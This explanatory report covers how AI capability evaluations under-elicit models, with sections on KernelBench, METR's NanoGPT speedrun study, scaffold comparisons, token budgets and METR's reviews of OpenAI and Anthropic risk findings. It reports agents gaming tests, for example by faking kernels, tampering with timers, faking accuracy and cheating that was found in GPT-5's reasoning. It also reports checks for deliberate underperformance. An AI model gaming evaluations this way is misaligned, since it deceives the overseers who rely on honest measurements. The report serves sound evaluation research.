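In *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revised version, most tasks in these two levels should take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The running time of ReLU, a simple operation, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also rearranged tasks whose answers never changed, including ones that applied softmax to a single number. It was more lenient than METR and kept some tasks with redundant steps, reasoning that real programs have them too.

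The lab recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. A kernel can't finish sooner than

minimum time = max(calculations / peak calculation speed, bytes moved / memory speed).

Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion calculations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds cannot have done all the calculations. This test would miss a cheating kernel with a believable time. The lab has seen models call PyTorch's own fast routines instead of writing a kernel, or write one that the program never uses. It reports that new exploits appear whenever it blocks the old ones.

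### What $10,000 per run achieved on the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. An agent that starts from a recent record has to improve on code that skilled people have already optimised, whereas most KernelBench tasks start from plain PyTorch. The work also resembles real AI research, since a contributor invented Muon, a training method now in wide use, for the speedrun.

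In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Let a(x) be the agent's speedup, in per cent, after it has spent x dollars. If people achieve 1% for every $2,500, the horizon is the value of x at which

a(x) = x / 2,500.

The agent is the better choice up to a certain budget, above which people are. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, which METR considers a good description of the agents it had seen.

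To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Those records had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record. It scaled up the estimates because they were too low for the six records it could check, and got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

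Six models then each worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days, and the scaffold prompted it to continue if it tried to stop early. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

| Model | Speedup after the extra runs | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
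| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models had horizons of at least $600, but no higher than Opus 4.8's. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress during their runs, but all of it was noise. Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement saved about 1.3 seconds. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have brought a 4% gain.

Even the confirmed gains were not all useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, but described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target accuracy, because they were too fragile.

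The horizons are rough estimates. If 1% of human progress costs $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The estimate of human costs leaves out GPUs, while experiments made up 70–90% of what most agents spent. It also leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one contributor estimated at 500 hours over a year. The speedups of 1% and 1.5% don't depend on any of these estimates.

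METR thought its scaffold was inefficient and expected a better one to lower the cost but probably not to raise the largest speedup. It did not test this with a second scaffold. Developers make the same kind of judgement about g, the remaining gain from better elicitation. For GPT-5, the result still gives some support to OpenAI's negative finding at launch, because a large budget and a scaffold that kept the model working revealed no hidden ability on this task.

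The study also provides little evidence about today's best models, because METR did not test newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Four months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The speedrun study did not measure how much people gain from working with an AI agent, which is how most researchers use one.

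### How choosing the best run creates a gain

Noise can look like progress because an agent keeps the versions that score best. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on average, but each timing varies by chance, with a standard deviation of half a second. An agent tries a number of changes that have no effect, times each version once and keeps the fastest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the results would on average look like this:

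| Useless changes tried | Fastest time | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 seconds | 0% |
| 10 | 99.2 seconds | 0.8% |
| 100 | 98.7 seconds | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.4 seconds | 1.6% |

After 100 useless changes, the agent seems to have achieved about as much as Opus 4.8 really did. If someone then times the chosen version 40 more times, the average will almost certainly be between 99.8 and 100.2 seconds, and the apparent speedup will be gone. In METR's study, GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of its solution, which gave it many chances to pick one that only looked better by chance.

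Reporting the best of many attempts is fair when the measurement is accurate. *CudaForge* (2025), another scaffold for writing kernels, scores each task by the fastest correct kernel among all the candidates. A user could pick the fastest kernel the same way, and a real speedup would hold up when measured again. The best score is misleading when chance decides which attempt looks best, or when the choice depends on test scores that a user wouldn't have.

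Luck can also inflate a result when a group tries many versions of a scaffold on a benchmark and publishes the highest score. But even the best of 1,000 equally good scaffolds would typically lead by only a little over three standard errors. On MLE-bench, R&D-Agent led AIDE with o1-preview by more than six standard errors, so choosing a lucky run can't plausibly explain the gap.

### The missing failures

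Groups also choose which projects to publish. METR warns that reports of AI agents improving on leading research code are "biased towards successes", which makes it hard to generalise from them. A group whose new scaffold lowers a model's score has little reason to publish the result or submit it to a leaderboard.

Suppose new scaffolds raise a model's score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and groups publish only gains of more than 5 points. They would publish about 27% of the projects, with an average gain of 8 points. Even if every published figure were correct, a reader would think the typical gain was four times as large as it is.

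Nobody knows how many failed attempts accompanied the published gains in Kaggle competitions, GPU code and the reproduction of papers. When researchers report every model they tested, some models score worse with a different scaffold. The scaffold that nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9 points lower on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The published gains therefore probably overstate how much a new scaffold usually adds. They are better evidence of how much one can add, which a developer needs to know to rule out an ability.

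### Checks that a higher result should pass

A scaffold or program should also work on tasks that weren't used to develop it. When Lange, Sun and colleagues tried their kernels on inputs of new sizes, some of the simpler ones lost much of their advantage, while a kernel for part of an image classifier kept it. The agent also shouldn't have learned the answers in training. METR first started some speedrun agents from a November 2024 record, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed improvements it had memorized from later records. METR left those runs out of its main results and started again from the March 2026 record, after checking that the models had no knowledge of later records. MLE-bench is weaker in this respect because its competitions are public and some leak their answers.

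Repeated runs can check a high result only if they come after someone has chosen it, because the scores that led to the choice are likely to be too high. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n, so 40 runs reduce it to about a sixth. Few groups can do that many on a benchmark where a single run takes a day. The CORE-Bench comparison of Claude Code with CORE-Agent, for example, used single runs.

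**Inspection for cheating.** NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents that can run code have many ways to exploit a faulty test. In early versions of METR's speedrun task, agents tried to interfere with the timer and fake the model's accuracy, so METR moved both measurements into files that the agents couldn't edit. Someone should also read the winning code, or have a model read it. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases, while held-out tests added little. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) describes a similar inspection of Sakana's published kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct, rejected it if it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, and moved on to the next until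 one passed.

Showing that a gain came from a better scaffold requires comparing the new scaffold with the old one at the same cost, or plotting both scores against spending, as METR did for the speedrun. R&D-Agent beat AIDE with the same 24-hour limit, and Claude Code beat CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench for about half the money. METR's kernel agents cost far more than the original tests, so their gains reflect extra spending as well as a better method. Those gains still show that a cheap launch test understated the model's ability, provided that its users would be willing to spend as much.

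## Why did the later tests get more out of the models?

A new scaffold usually changes many things at once. METR's KernelAgent, for instance, gave models documentation, feedback on their code and hundreds of attempts, so we can't tell from its gains which of these mattered most. Separating the causes requires changing one part at a time while keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university, found that models in Kaggle competitions gained most from working directly on a computer, and that elaborate scaffolds added little beyond that. But some of the study's other results, along with other research on how much agents can spend, suggest that testers still need to worry about under-elicitation.

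### How the study worked

Every agent had the same computer, with one A100 GPU, and the main comparisons allowed 24 hours per competition. The researchers ran open-weight models on their own servers and used GLM 5.2 for most experiments. They ran each competition several times and compared any two set-ups, A and B, by their average difference:

Δ = (1/T) × Σ (A's medal rate in competition t − B's medal rate in competition t),

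where T is the number of competitions. Subtracting within each competition keeps easy and hard ones from blurring the comparison. The researchers then resampled the runs to get a 95% interval, and called a difference significant if the interval excluded zero. These intervals allow for luck between runs but not for the choice of competitions.

All but one of the competitions were among the 30 that OpenAI had used for GPT-5. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, a 2026 version of GPT-5's system card lists OpenAI's 30. The researchers replaced the competition that used pictures of molecules, because of its licence.

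Their list helps to show whether GPT-5 scored no more than 9% in the Kaggle results because OpenAI had picked hard competitions. The 29 competitions that both sets share include 5 easy, 20 medium and 4 hard ones. If R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals at its usual rate for each difficulty level, it would win about 8.5 of the 29 on average, or 29%. The harder selection therefore explains a drop from 35% to about 29%, but probably not to 9%. Anyone can now use the list to replace this estimate with an exact count.

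### Letting the model run its own code

The first experiment compared a chat version with a coding environment. In the chat version, the model received the task and a summary of the data, and had to reply with a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and, if it failed, sent back the error and prompted the model for a corrected version. In the coding environment, the model could open files, run commands and try out small pieces of code before training its final model. In each version, the model had six hours to produce one entry.

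Access to the coding environment gave the largest gain in the study. The two strongest models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, improved a lot, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 31B did better. The chat version already included error messages, so the gain must have come from other things the environment allows, such as looking at the data and testing ideas with little effort.

AIDE, which OpenAI used for its first MLE-bench results, works like the chat version. The original KernelBench test was even stricter because the model couldn't run its code at all.

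### Search strategies and teams of agents

Most Kaggle scaffolds also decide which earlier program the model should improve next. Brilliantov and colleagues tried four strategies with GLM 5.2, each using a series of short coding sessions:

- Chain continues from the latest program.
- Greedy continues from the program with the best score on held-back data.
- Best-of-N starts afresh each time and keeps the best result.
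- UCB1 balances programs that have done well against ones that the agent has neglected.

UCB1 gives each program a priority of

r + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (m + 1)),

where r is the rank of the best result the program has led to, scaled from 0 to 1, N is the number of programs so far, and m is the number of times the agent has built directly on this one. Suppose there are 10 programs. The top-ranked one, after three follow-ups, has a priority of 1 + 0.58 = 1.58. A middling one with no follow-ups has 0.5 + 1.16 = 1.66, so the agent tries that one next.

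None of the four had a significant advantage over another. UCB1 led Best-of-N by 5.3 points in medal rate, the widest gap, with an interval from −1.1 to 11.8. There could therefore be a real difference of several points, but nothing close to the tenfold difference between MLAB and AIDE with GPT-4o in 2024.

The researchers then dropped the search strategy. In their new set-up, Malena, the model works in one session for the full 24 hours, and the scaffold prompts it to continue whenever it stops. The model can also register entries, check the time and run jobs in the background. Malena won medals in 59.4% of competitions (95% interval 54.8–63.9%) and significantly beat each of the four strategies, by 6.6 to 11.9 points.

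Part of Malena's lead over Best-of-N came from choosing the right entry. Both would have beaten about 71% of the human competitors on average if someone who knew the test scores had chosen the best entry. When the choice depended on held-back data, Malena beat 69% and Best-of-N 64%. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that Best-of-N did worse because each short session holds back different data, so scores from different sessions aren't comparable. This difficulty in choosing is the problem with o1-preview's 34.1% for eight attempts, which assumed that someone could always recognise the best one.

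Adding agents did not help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, the medal rates were:

| Set-up | Medal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) |
| One agent that delegates work to others | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) |
| Three agents that send each other messages | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) |

Only the last set-up was significantly worse than a single agent. But the three agents shared one computer, so each had less computing power. The experiment doesn't show what three agents could do with a GPU each.

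### One plain session against four elaborate scaffolds

Because a simplified copy of a search strategy might miss what makes a real scaffold work, Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds with the same models, hardware and time limit as Malena. MLEvolve is the closest to AIDE, with a search tree and a model that only writes text. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and assigns experiments to separate sessions. AiScientist passes records between agents in shared files, and ScienceFlow runs several workers in parallel. The researchers first repaired four faulty competitions, three of which leaked answers.

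The table gives medal rates on the 30 competitions, with 95% intervals. A dash means that they did not report that combination.

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% (55.6–64.4) | 62.5% (58.3–66.7) | 44.4% (37.8–51.1) | 17.8% (14.4–21.1) |
| Arbor | 60.0% (56.7–63.3) | 45.8% (41.7–50.0) | 50.0% (45.6–54.4) | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% (46.7–57.8) | 47.1% (42.3–52.2) | 45.6% (40.0–51.1) | 20.0% (15.6–24.4) |
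| MLEvolve | 50.0% (46.7–54.4) | 39.2% (35.0–42.5) | 26.7% (21.1–32.2) | 22.2% (17.8–26.7) |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% (18.9–30.0) | 34.4% (28.9–40.0) | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena was significantly ahead of all four. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor on medals but beat a slightly larger share of the human competitors. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor scored 5.6 points higher than Malena, with an interval from 13.3 points ahead to 2.2 behind. Brilliantov and colleagues write that the plain session matched or beat every scaffold on these three models, but they count this last result as a match even though Arbor may well be better.

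Gemma 4 31B is the exception. It beat about 43% of the human competitors with MLEvolve, compared with 32% in the plain session. That difference was significant, but the difference in medals was too small to be sure of. A weaker model may still need a scaffold to organise its work, which would fit R&D-Agent's success with o1-preview, a model from 2024.

The researchers also tried *NatureBench*, where agents try to beat the published results of papers from Nature journals. On 40 of its tasks, GLM 5.2 had a success rate of 21.7% with Malena and 17.5% with AiScientist, while Kimi K3 had 26.7% with Malena and 27.1% with AiScientist. The intervals around these rates all overlap, so the plain session again did about as well. Both scaffolds scored much higher than MLEvolve, but MLEvolve submitted fewer solutions for grading, and the benchmark counts only the best one.

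Malena is the researchers' own system, so they might have tuned it more carefully than the other scaffolds. They tried to reduce this risk by fixing bugs in the others and testing different settings. Malena also cost more to run. With GLM 5.2, the model cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, mainly because the model processes the history of a single long session again at every step. Renting the GPU for a day cost more than either, at $24 to $85.

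### Training for the scaffold and for the task

Current models can manage a day-long session partly because developers now train them to use tools. In the first experiment, the final versions of the DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the coding environment than the preview versions did. Brilliantov and colleagues propose that this training now does work that scaffolds used to do. They did not train any models, so they could not test this directly.

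A developer may also train a model to use a particular scaffold, which may be one reason Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. An outside tester would then get less out of the model with a different scaffold, even a well-made one. The developer's own scaffold would be a sensible first choice, but it may not be the best for every task.

Further training can also raise a model's score, but it is slow for machine learning tasks because each attempt means training another model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) sped it up by generating artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples. This cut the average time to run a program from almost 200 seconds to under 15. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high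 score.

On the easy part of MLE-bench, the medal rates of three small Qwen3 models were 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary fine-tuning on examples. A medal rate of 20%, for example, would have risen to between 24% and 33%. The models also did better in scaffolds they had not trained with, so they had learned more than how to use one scaffold.

METR's fine-tuned GPT-4o had also almost caught up with o3-mini on a small set of GPU tasks. Neither experiment is a same-model comparison, because training changes the model. But developers can train their own models further, and anyone can further train an open-weight model, so g, the allowance for better elicitation, should cover training too.

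### Is the scaffold gap shrinking?

In early 2025, the best available scaffold was much better than a simple one. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. By October 2026, most elaborate scaffolds were no better than a plain session for strong models, at least in Kaggle competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who studied 35 releases of software engineering scaffolds and found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same.

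Elaborate scaffolds have lost much of their advantage over good simple ones, but the choice of scaffold still matters. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of the competitions with Malena and 24.4% with ScienceFlow, a recent scaffold built for this kind of research. Someone who had tested it only with ScienceFlow would have underestimated its medal rate by 38 points, a larger gap than any in the leaderboard's same-model comparisons.

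Small changes in settings also affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Flash, run in MLEvolve at maximum reasoning effort, won no medals in 10 competitions. At medium effort its medal rate was 25%, because it wrote much less before each step and could try more than three times as many programs in the same 24 hours. With GLM 5.2 in Malena, four automatic reminders of the time lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. A tester trying to get the best out of a model could easily choose maximum effort and regular reminders.

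Outside coding, some evidence suggests that the gap isn't shrinking. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. (He is not the Starace who led the work on PaperBench.) On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of any model, 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

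That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points, compared with 20 for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of its low scores. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, so they may have needed more help with planning than usual. The result is a good reason not to assume that stronger models need less elicitation, but it is only weak evidence that they need more.

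### More attempts, more time and more tokens

Even with a good scaffold, an agent can run out of money or time. The effect of a larger budget first became clear in 2024 with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at the same tasks. The tasks included speeding up a GPU kernel and fine-tuning a small language model, and people and agents could check their scores as they worked.

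With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counting, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of those solutions were no better than the starting point, but a few were excellent, including a kernel that was better than any written by the nine experts who tried that task.

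Whether the agents looked better or worse than people therefore depended on the time budget. They would have looked better than experts at research in a two-hour test and much worse in a 32-hour one. But the agents' own scores also kept rising with more attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker, who worked on RE-Bench, recalls that METR's staff had expected the scores to level off soon, but they never quite did.

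Becker argues that many other benchmarks probably understate what agents can do, because they allow far less work than a person would put in. An adequate budget, in his view, would let an agent continue until its score stops rising, or until it has cost more than a person doing the same task. He gives several examples:

- In WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks, a person would need a few hours for each, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. Agents spend a few dollars at most.
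- In PostTrainBench, agents have 10 hours to train a language model for a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- In PaperBench, the human experts had four times as long as the agents.

The argument makes sense, but these examples don't prove it. Nobody reran WeirdML with hundreds of dollars per task, and the longer runs in PostTrainBench may have scored higher because they were going well. In a partial test in PaperBench, o1 gained less than two points when it had three times as long. Becker accepts that models of that period levelled off after a few hours and expects the models of 2026 to make better use of the time.

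In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested agents with different limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million.

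Longer tasks need more tokens. Across software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found roughly that

tokens needed ∝ (time a skilled person needs)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An agent with a fixed token limit therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which matter most for judging whether it could do a researcher's job. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 40 minutes 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks of about 4 hours at the same success rate.

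Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If a developer keeps the same token budget for each launch test, its scores will therefore fall increasingly short of what its models can do. METR (2026) similarly expects new models to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

However, a larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. Agents can do some checking on Kaggle entries, but Brilliantov and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 10 hours, with only occasional jumps after that.

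Agents also appear to run out of useful things to do sooner than people. The philosopher Toby Ord points to a chart from METR's work on GPT-5, in which people could complete longer and longer tasks for more pay, while every agent eventually levelled off. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) goes further, arguing that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. METR compares this to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and so fills one basket quickly but can't fill a second from the same tree. The NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this, as $10,000 bought a speedup of at most 1.5%.

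These findings are compatible because a larger budget helps a model only until it reaches its limit, and newer models reach theirs at larger budgets. A developer can check whether a test reached the limit by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has not measured the model's best performance.

### How common weak testing is

Most evaluations of AI are academic papers in fields such as medicine, education and law, rather than launch tests. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI models between 2022 and 2026. They had the full text of 4,766 and relied on the title and abstract for the rest.

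The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers didn't say when they tested the models, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also have been prepared more carefully than most.

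Using an old model is a different problem from under-elicitation, but the papers also reported little about how they had tested their models. Among the full texts, only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools stated whether the model had access to them, and only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. Just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not only about the model tested.

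Several small shortcomings can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If their effects are independent, 63% of the performance remains (0.95⁹). If each setting preserves 90%, only 39% remains. In practice, settings interact, and a good choice of one can partly make up for a bad choice of another.

A paper that doesn't mention tools may still have used them, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a better set-up. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind than papers with positive ones. But their figures show that a reader of a typical paper can't tell how hard anyone tried to get a good result from the model.

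## Did later outside reviews overturn a launch-time finding?

METR, which carried out the GPU and speedrun studies, has also reviewed the case for "no" directly, sometimes with access to confidential data. In August 2025, it judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to transform AI research. In May 2026, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but not with the argument for it. Six months later, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, close to the pace described in Anthropic's threshold.

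### GPT-5 and OpenAI's assurance

METR tested GPT-5 before its release and judged it unlikely that the model would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower, requiring only an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-5 could have reached High without coming near a tenfold speed-up, so METR's judgement neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's finding.

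METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that no known elicitation technique drastically improved GPT-5's performance. METR's own tests measured only what GPT-5 did with METR's scaffolds and budget. To conclude that the model could not do far better, METR also needed a limit on the gain still available from better elicitation. OpenAI had built the model and was in a better position to know. If its staff had found a scaffold that let GPT-5 complete much longer tasks and had not disclosed it, METR's scores would have been badly misleading.

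OpenAI filled out what METR calls an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but it also uncovered many cases of cheating.

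The assurance came from the company that METR was assessing, and an outsider can't easily check it. It covers only "known" techniques, not ones that people discover later, and the word "drastically" still allows for large gains.

Outside groups got much better Kaggle results from GPT-5 within two months. That doesn't make the assurance false, because a medal rate is weak evidence of how much faster researchers would work, and OpenAI may not have known of the scaffolds those groups used. In METR's later speedrun study, GPT-5 made no lasting improvement with a budget of up to $10,000. None of this evidence suggests that the model could have sped up research tenfold.

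### The staff survey behind Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's tests were becoming less useful by the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *wunan's Shortform* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, *RE-Bench*'s first author, complaining that the system card offered very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. The model scored close to the maximum on all the relevant tests, and its heaviest users at Anthropic reported a median doubling of their productivity. Wijk suspected that their figures were too high, but thought that, taken at face value, they implied faster progress than even the most aggressive forecasts.

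In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. Anthropic argued that the risk of any of them causing a catastrophe by automating research, in any field, was very low. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed the argument for about seven weeks and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

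METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50%. Anthropic would therefore have recorded the same result whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at zero, even though 40% is far from a very low risk.

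METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because its own research had shown that people badly misjudge how AI affects their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of that study, a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks. The programmers thought AI tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

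Those programmers overrated AI, so if Anthropic's staff did too, the true answer would be an even firmer "no". But staff had to predict how well the model would do after several more months of work on its scaffold, which is harder than judging current tools. METR was especially sceptical that people could make such predictions for a model they had not used for long. The survey was therefore least reliable for estimating g, which is what Anthropic most needed it for.

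METR considered some other faults minor:

- The survey's title and opening announced that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level.
- The table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have nudged people towards a "no".
- Anthropic's selective follow-ups could have biased the result. METR read summaries of the five conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure, but thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation.
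- Sixteen people is a small sample.

Anthropic's final count of zero also contained an error. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The correct result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one unknown.

Fifteen answers can't rule out a sizeable minority view. Suppose 18% of the research staff thought the model could do the job. If Anthropic had picked 15 staff members at random, there would still be a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) that none of them held that view.

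METR's other main objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR said progress might still become much faster if AI handled all the engineering, experiments and analysis and people only chose what to study. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

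### Why METR still agreed about Opus 4.6

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had evidence from outside the Risk Report, including its own tests of the model. People had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's published evidence.

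The finding therefore held up, but partly because of months of uneventful public use, which Anthropic could not have cited at launch. Someone deciding in February whether to trust the "no" would have had a weaker case for it than METR had in May.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, and METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to remove only confidential details. Anthropic removed nothing from this review and let METR say publicly throughout that it was under way. A company with a veto could still block a more damaging review.

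### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. It had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

METR also reviewed this report, along with a private version and other confidential data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This disputes a published finding more directly than METR's May review did. But the report could understate the acceleration and still be right about whether it had reached a doubling, and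 Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its own estimate.

METR published its largest investigation on November 5, 2026, under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR features on its home page. The work took 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. In passages that thezvi quotes at length, METR describes its access as unprecedented. It received:

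- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents had spent on them
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with important staff

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. It could also redact any confidential information before publication, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative when it redacted a report of about 100 pages. METR could say that its findings depended on redacted material but could not show that material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

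Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because faster development elsewhere would worsen the risk that METR was investigating. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis the way they can repeat a Kaggle result whose scaffold is public.

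### The 1.9x estimate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Anthropic had also used to assess Opus 5. METR compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A result of 1.9 means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old pace.

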